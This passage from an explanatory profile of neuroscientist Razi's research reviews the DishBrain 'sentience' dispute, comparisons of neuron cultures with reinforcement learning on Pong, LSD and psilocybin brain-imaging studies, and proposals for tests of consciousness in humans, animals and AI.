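The word "sentience" was more controversial than the theory. Kagan and colleagues used it in their title and defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. This definition does not require subjective experience, and they did not test for such experience. Razi also used the word in Monash University's press release, where he described "a task in which they exhibit sentience" and explained that the cells did this by controlling the paddle through sensing.

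Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) objected to the paper's claims in a letter to the same journal, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*. Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote the letter, and 28 others commented on the draft and signed it. According to Fierce Biotech's *Neuron, meet silicon*, the signatories argued that the paper's use of "intelligence" and "sentience" did not rest on any established consensus about what the words mean. They warned that overselling results damages the credibility of science and that the claim could start ethical debates "fueled by misunderstanding". They also called the results too weak to support the conclusions.

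Razi was second author of the reply, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that they had used "sentience" in a "deflationary" sense, one that claims less than the everyday meaning. They compared it to "surprise" and "belief", which have plain mathematical meanings in work on the free energy principle, and pointed out that other researchers had counted at least 71 definitions of intelligence. They denied overselling, but admitted that their introduction had left out earlier studies the critics identified, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

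The critics have the better case about the word "sentience". Researchers are entitled to define technical terms, and a glossary would help readers of the paper, but many people who saw only the title or the press release would take the word to mean the capacity to feel, as it usually does in discussions of animal welfare. The word has spread, and the subtitle of *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of DishBrain, refers to "silicon sentience". The reply also barely addresses the complaint that the results were weak, a complaint that matters more to the science.

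### Cultures against algorithms

Razi's next large DishBrain paper was *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), on which he was fifth of six authors. It compared the cultures' learning speed with that of deep reinforcement learning, in which an artificial neural network learns from rewards by trial and error.

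The team compared three algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO), each trained from scratch 150 times, with 174 sessions of human cultures and 110 of mouse cultures. A culture got through about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so the team gave each algorithm 70. The cultures averaged more hits per rally in the last 15 minutes than any of the algorithms, and only the cultures' rally length improved significantly. With tens of thousands of rallies, all three algorithms overtook the cultures.

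The team recognised that images might put the algorithms at a disadvantage, because a network has to learn what to look for in them. It therefore tried three kinds of input:

- a 40-by-40-pixel image showing the difference between two successive frames
- four numbers for the positions of the ball and the two ends of the paddle
- two numbers for the position of the ball alone, meant to resemble what the cultures received

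The cultures had longer rallies than the algorithms in all three versions, but the last two may not be fair tests. In the four-number version, as Khajehnejad and colleagues describe it, the algorithm received the change in each number since the previous frame, which would indicate how far the ball and paddle had moved but not where they were. In the two-number version, it received no information about the paddle, which would hamper it however quickly it learned. The cultures did receive this information, according to the methods section of the 2022 paper, because the electrodes indicated the ball's position relative to the paddle. The team reports the longer training runs only for images, so it doesn't show that the algorithms could master the game at all with the simpler inputs.

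The comparison also depends on the choice of algorithms. DQN dates from 2015 and PPO from 2017, and the team left out newer methods designed to learn from less data. The study shows that the cultures improved within 70 rallies while these three algorithms, set up in this way, barely did, but it does not establish a general advantage for living neurons.

The paper also reports that connections between 30 representative recording sites became stronger on average during play but not at rest. These connections are correlations, known as functional connectivity, which Razi's own modelling work tries to go beyond. The cultures received stimulation only during play, and the play sessions were twice as long as the rest sessions. Either difference could have contributed to the change, whether or not the cultures learned.

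### Active inference in software

Razi also works on software agents that use active inference, with collaborators including Aswin Paul, a co-author of the 2025 paper. Such an agent has an explicit generative model, which includes the effects of its own actions, and it chooses the actions with the lowest expected free energy. The programmer also has to specify which observations the agent should expect or prefer, since otherwise it would have no reason to return the ball. Khajehnejad and colleagues reported that such an agent learned Pong faster than the deep reinforcement learning algorithms, but that its performance depended heavily on its settings and it used more power than the cultures. The advantage of software is that researchers can inspect the agent's model and change one part at a time. Nobody can yet do this with a culture, which is only assumed to have such a model.

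### Learning without forgetting

In July 2023 Razi's team won almost A$600,000 from Australia's National Intelligence and Security Discovery Research Grants programme. According to Monash University's *Research to merge human brain cells with AI secures national defence funding*, Razi leads the project in collaboration with Cortical Labs. The project studies continual learning, the ability to acquire new skills without losing old ones. An artificial network trained on one task can lose that ability when it trains on a second, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Razi planned to find out whether brain cell cultures can avoid this, work out the biological mechanisms, and use them to design better AI.

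The obvious way to study forgetting is to teach a culture one task, then another, and then test it on the first again. But the 2022 cultures did not reliably remember even one task between sessions, so the team would have to solve that problem before it could say much about forgetting.

Razi told Do in February 2023 that machines can't learn multiple tasks, and the July announcement stated that current AI cannot learn continually. These claims are too sweeping as of late 2026. Large AI models handle many tasks because developers train them on many together, and they can pick up a new one from instructions or examples without any change to their stored connections. Forgetting is still a risk when developers retrain a model on new material alone, but that is a narrower problem.

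Razi was more cautious about computers made of brain cells, which he called "truly futuristic sci-fi stuff" with a roadmap to 2040. In the short term, he saw DishBrain mainly as a living model for testing ideas about how brains work. The grant project is due to end in December 2026. In August 2025, Khajehnejad and colleagues still listed long-term learning in the cultures and the transfer of learning to other tasks as open questions.

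## Psychedelics and the study of consciousness

Razi studies psychedelic drugs mainly to learn how consciousness works, and secondarily to help find treatments. He told Steinkamp he was curious how the brain can "generate its own reality" and what happens when the model behind it loosens or breaks. Psychedelics give him a rare chance to induce such changes in a controlled setting and to image people's brains while they hallucinate or lose their sense of self.

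Razi takes a Bayesian view of perception, in which the brain combines incoming signals with prior expectations and gives more weight to whichever it treats as more precise. A drug that changes these weights should change what a person perceives, even if the signals stay the same. Razi considers psychedelics ideal for testing such theories, including the free energy principle, though presumably the tests would be of particular models built with it.

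### LSD and the thalamus

In *Effective connectivity changes in LSD-induced altered states of consciousness in humans* (2019), Preller, Razi and colleagues tested a theory about the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to the cortex. Franz Vollenweider, the Zurich psychiatrist who was the paper's last author, had proposed with Mark Geyer that the thalamus filters these signals, and that if psychedelics open the filter, the cortex receives more than it can handle. The theory predicts that LSD strengthens the thalamus's influence on the cortex and weakens the influence on the thalamus from the ventral striatum, which normally helps control the filter.

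Twenty-five healthy adults, 19 men and 6 women, attended three sessions two weeks apart. In random order, they took placebo only, 100 micrograms of LSD, or the same dose an hour after ketanserin, a drug that blocks the serotonin 2A receptor. Neither they nor the staff were told which treatment they received in each session. The team fitted spectral DCM to a ten-minute resting scan that began 75 minutes after the dose, using four regions: the thalamus, the ventral striatum, the posterior cingulate cortex and part of the temporal cortex.

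Preller and colleagues made two comparisons. The first set both LSD conditions together against placebo, and the second set LSD alone against LSD with ketanserin. The table gives the changes in hertz that had a probability above 95%:

| Connection | Both LSD conditions against placebo | LSD alone against LSD with ketanserin |
|---|---|---|
| Thalamus to ventral striatum | stronger, 0.088 | stronger, 0.143 |
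| Thalamus to posterior cingulate | – | stronger, 0.276 |
| Thalamus to temporal cortex | weaker, 0.275 | – |
| Ventral striatum to thalamus | weaker, 0.184 | – |
| Ventral striatum to posterior cingulate | weaker, 0.139 | – |
| Ventral striatum to temporal cortex (inhibitory) | weaker, 0.325 | stronger, 0.169 |
| Posterior cingulate to ventral striatum | stronger, 0.047 | – |
| Posterior cingulate to thalamus (inhibitory) | – | weaker, 0.098 |
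| Posterior cingulate, self-inhibition | weaker, 0.091 | – |
| Temporal cortex, self-inhibition | – | stronger, 0.18 |

The results partly supported both predictions. Under LSD, the thalamus had more influence on the posterior cingulate, and the ventral striatum had less influence on the thalamus. But the thalamus also had less influence on the temporal cortex, so the team concluded that LSD opens the filter only towards certain parts of the cortex.

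Ketanserin blocked all of LSD's subjective effects but did not detectably change the weakened link from the striatum to the thalamus. The weakened link therefore can't be enough to produce the experience. Preller and colleagues suggest that it may matter only when LSD also stimulates the 2A receptor.

The link from thalamus to posterior cingulate is a better candidate, although the evidence for it comes only from the second comparison. If ketanserin only cancelled LSD's effect on this link, the average of the two LSD conditions should still be above placebo, but the first comparison detected no such rise. The rise may have been too small to detect, or ketanserin may also weaken the link by itself. The study did not test ketanserin without LSD, a limitation the team acknowledges.

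The team also joined all 25 people's scans end to end before fitting the model. This gave steadier estimates but no individual results, so the team could not check whether people with larger connectivity changes had stronger experiences.

*What fMRI studies say about the nature of the psychedelic effect*, a review, describes another experiment relevant to the theory. LSD strengthened the thalamus's influence on both sensory and higher-level cortex, while MDMA and amphetamine strengthened its influence only on sensory cortex. This suggests that a stronger influence on higher-level regions, such as the posterior cingulate, may distinguish psychedelics from other stimulating drugs.

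The Zurich group had collected the scans for a larger study and already analysed them in other ways. Razi very likely contributed the modelling, since he had helped develop the method.

### PsiConnect

Razi told Steinkamp that in 2019 even getting psilocybin was extremely hard, and that his team's ethics application was the first in Australia to propose giving psychedelics to healthy people. The study's entry in a clinical trials registry, ANZCTR's *PsiConnect*, gives a target of 60 participants. The team ended up with 62, none of whom had taken a psychedelic before.

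All participants had fMRI and EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, about a week before taking psilocybin and again after a single 19 mg dose. According to New Atlas' *Landmark study upends how we think the brain responds to psychedelics*, participants in the fMRI session rested for five minutes, followed a guided meditation for five and listened to music for seven, all with their eyes closed. They then watched a silent five-minute film of moving clouds.

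About half of the participants first took an eight-week mindfulness course. It made no measurable difference to the acute experience or to brain connectivity, according to epocrates' *Psilocybin brain changes track setting, backing session design* (2026), so the team pooled the two groups. The comparison was weak because the team assigned people by class availability rather than at random.

The main paper, *Psychedelics Align Brain Activity with Context*, came out as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in August 2026. Half of the participants ranked the session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives.

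The results on standard measures were consistent with earlier studies. Functional modularity, the degree to which brain activity divides into separate networks, fell in all four conditions. With eyes closed, sensory regions became less connected to the rest of the brain, while higher-level regions became more connected. Brain activity with eyes closed also came to resemble activity with eyes open. In the visual network, the difference in overall connectivity between eyes closed and eyes open shrank by 85%, according to The Debrief's *Major Study Finds Hidden Order in the Psychedelic Brain*.

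The EEG recordings showed a similar convergence. This is useful support because psilocybin might distort fMRI by affecting blood flow directly, and EEG doesn't depend on blood flow.

### Order over time

Standard measures average over a whole scan, which can hide changes during it. If two networks have a correlation of 0.6 in the first half of a scan and -0.6 in the second, the average is zero, the same as for two unrelated networks.

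The team therefore used machine learning to follow each person's brain activity from moment to moment. One of its tools was CEBRA, according to a commentary on the preprint by Holdrinet, Eltaani and Clini (2025). CEBRA uses contrastive learning, in which an algorithm compares moments and learns a simplified map that places related moments close together and unrelated ones far apart, so a scan becomes a path through the map.

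A classifier used these paths to predict whether someone was resting, meditating, listening to music or watching the film. Its predictions were more accurate under psilocybin. Nearly half of the improvement came from the visual network and the default mode network, which is involved in thinking about oneself. These two networks became more alike under the drug, while the patterns for the four activities became more distinct.

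The patterns were clearest in people who reported bliss, unity and a weaker boundary between themselves and their surroundings. They were less clear in people who had mainly visual effects, and Stoliker told Nautilus (*What a Blissful Psychedelic Trip Looks Like Inside the Brain*, 2026) that no such order developed in people who felt anxious or confused. Modularity, by contrast, did not predict who would have an intense experience.

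Stoliker and colleagues use "embeddedness" for the feeling that accompanies these patterns. ScienceAlert quotes them defining it as "a perceptual and cognitive realization of being part of a unified whole". One participant told the researchers, "I melded with the MRI machine, floor, walls, air." The preprint's abstract also uses the word for a state that arises when brain networks for internal and external processing integrate. Using the word only for the experience would be clearer, because the study set out to find whether the experience accompanies that brain state.

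How clearly the classifier separated the activities was related to the intensity of the experience. It was also related, "more modestly" according to epocrates, to changes the next day in questionnaire responses about patience, inner peace, and connection to oneself, other people and nature.

Razi was the principal investigator and senior author, listed last of the preprint's 19 authors. Monash University's *World's largest study on psychedelic psilocybin finds organisation hidden in the chaos* names Stoliker as lead author and credits Novelli with the advanced imaging analyses and Khajehnejad with the machine learning. The main results concern correlations and classification rather than the directed influences that Razi's own methods estimate.

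### How much PsiConnect can show

The study had no placebo group, and the participants knew they were taking psilocybin. The large changes in connectivity are probably effects of the drug, since they agree with earlier research. But expectations could have affected how people described the experience and how they felt the next day. Participants had also already been through the procedure once by the time of the second scan.

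The order of activities may also be a problem. If everyone did them in the same order in the scanner, as New Atlas describes, the music always came longer after the dose than the rest period did. The classifier might then have detected changes in the drug's effect over time as well as changes in activity. A random order would have separated the two. The EEG session used a different order, with the film first, but the classifier results come from fMRI.

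Monash University announced that the strength of the brain's reorganisation "predicted" next-day improvements, but this statistical relationship doesn't show that one caused the other. Everyone took the same dose, but some people may have absorbed more of it or been more sensitive to it. A stronger drug effect could produce both clearer patterns and a better mood the next day. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because a stronger effect should also make some people more anxious, and anxiety was not associated with clearer patterns.

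People may also have responded more strongly to the music. Holdrinet and colleagues report that music-processing regions were more active under psilocybin, and that this increase was associated with higher scores for mystical experience. A stronger response would make the music scans easier to identify and would fit the claim that context matters, but it wouldn't require self and world to merge in the brain.

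The announcement also presents the findings as a challenge to the view that psychedelics make brain activity chaotic. Razi's statement that the brain "isn't just descending into disorder" is more careful. The study found more complex EEG signals under psilocybin, and Robin Carhart-Harris, who proposed in 2014 that psychedelics increase the brain's entropy, co-wrote the preprint. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026) described a study of 28 people in which more entropic brain activity was associated with psychological insight and later improvements in mental health. Brain activity can become less predictable overall and still depend more on what a person is doing.

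Two outside scientists commented on the study in Parshall's article *How psilocybin alters consciousness to create a sense of ‘oneness’*. Nico Dosenbach, a neurologist at Washington University in St. Louis, called sensitivity to context "a double-edged sword". He said therapists would need to provide a controlled, positive setting, making treatment more expensive and harder to deliver, though "not unrealistic". Lorenzo Pasquini, a neuroscientist at UCSF, noted that researchers disagree about whether the benefits come from the conscious experience or from the underlying changes in connectivity. In his view, the study doesn't settle this but hints that the experience matters.

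In the announcement, Razi said that the findings could help clinicians choose patients, settings and doses. He has said he prefers discovery to treatment, although he had told Steinkamp that the laboratory was moving slightly towards treatment. The participants were healthy, so the study can't show who would benefit from therapy. The brain measure also comes from scans taken under the drug, so it can't help decide who should take it. Stoliker told Nautilus that he would like to predict responses from scans taken beforehand, which would be much more useful. As epocrates points out, a questionnaire the next day is a simpler way to find out how someone responded.

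PsiConnect is the "world's largest" study only among those done at a single site with imaging during the drug's effects, a qualification that the announcement gives in its text but not in its headline. Stoliker said earlier studies typically had fewer than 30 people. In April 2026 an international group published a larger analysis of five psychedelics. It pooled scans from 267 people in 11 datasets, according to McGill University's *How psychedelic drugs change the brain*. Pooling gives larger numbers, but PsiConnect has the advantage that everyone had the same dose and procedure. Razi's team has made its data public, so other researchers can check the classifier result. *PsiConnect*, the paper that describes the dataset, reports follow-ups of up to a year, which could show whether the next-day changes lasted.

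### Tests for consciousness

People on psilocybin are conscious, even if their experience is strange. In 2021 Razi joined CIFAR's Brain, Mind & Consciousness programme, whose philosophers and neuroscientists also study the harder question of which beings are conscious at all. Thirteen of its members, including Razi, wrote a 2024 review in Trends in Cognitive Sciences, with Tim Bayne, a philosopher at Monash, as first author. The review's proposals are the group's rather than Razi's in particular.

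In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues define a "C-test" as a test of whether a person, animal or system is currently having subjective experience. A test of intelligence or self-regulation does not qualify unless researchers can show that the trait goes with consciousness. By this standard, DishBrain's moving a paddle would not by itself be evidence of consciousness, which was easy to miss in the dispute over "sentience".

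In one existing test, doctors ask an unresponsive patient to imagine playing tennis or walking through their home. If the patient's brain activity resembles that of healthy people doing the same, the patient passes. In another test, which doesn't require the patient to understand language, researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the electrical response is.

Bayne and colleagues classify tests for consciousness by the population they are for, their specificity (how rarely they give false positives), their sensitivity (how rarely they miss someone who is conscious) and how confident researchers can be in those two rates. Suppose 20 of 100 unresponsive patients are conscious, and a test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 95%. Eight conscious patients and four unconscious ones would pass. Of the 88 who failed, 12 would be conscious, so treating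 failure as proof of unconsciousness would be a serious mistake.

In practice nobody knows which 20 are conscious, so researchers can't directly count a test's errors. With patients, they can at least see who later recovers, but infants, animals and AI systems offer no equally clear outcome to check.

The group discusses three ways to validate tests:

- **Redeployment** adapts a test that people already accept. Doctors take a patient who squeezes a hand on request to be conscious, and the tennis test replaces the squeeze with brain activity.
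- **The theory-based strategy** derives tests from a theory of consciousness. Its weakness is that rival theories can give conflicting answers about the same system, as *Methodological issues in consciousness research* points out in the case of AI.
- **The iterative natural kind strategy** starts with every test that seems at all plausible. Researchers look for groups of tests that agree, try to find a mechanism that explains the agreement, refine the tests and repeat the process. The hope is that consciousness is a real category in nature, as copper is, and that good tests will converge on it.

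Bayne and colleagues suggest starting with difficult human cases, such as infants, fetuses and people with brain injuries, before moving on to animals, AI and neural organoids (small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in a laboratory). Brown, Paul and Birch, in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, object to leaving animals until later, because researchers can give many different tests to many species at different ages, which they need to do to find out which tests agree. They also ask why the review treats the magnetic-pulse test as potentially applicable to AI but not to birds.

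This is a good objection. An advantage of working with people is that many patients recover and infants grow up, so we may be able to check results against what they later report. But that is no reason to delay the animal research.

The disagreement is partly about which beings are "closest" to healthy human adults, since a language model resembles them in using words and an octopus in having a living brain. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* proposes comparing systems by what they are made of, how their parts affect one another and how their activity changes over time, instead of placing them on a single scale. Even so, a test that works in people may fail elsewhere. Bayne and colleagues note, for example, that following a command may be strong evidence of consciousness in a person but not in some AI systems.
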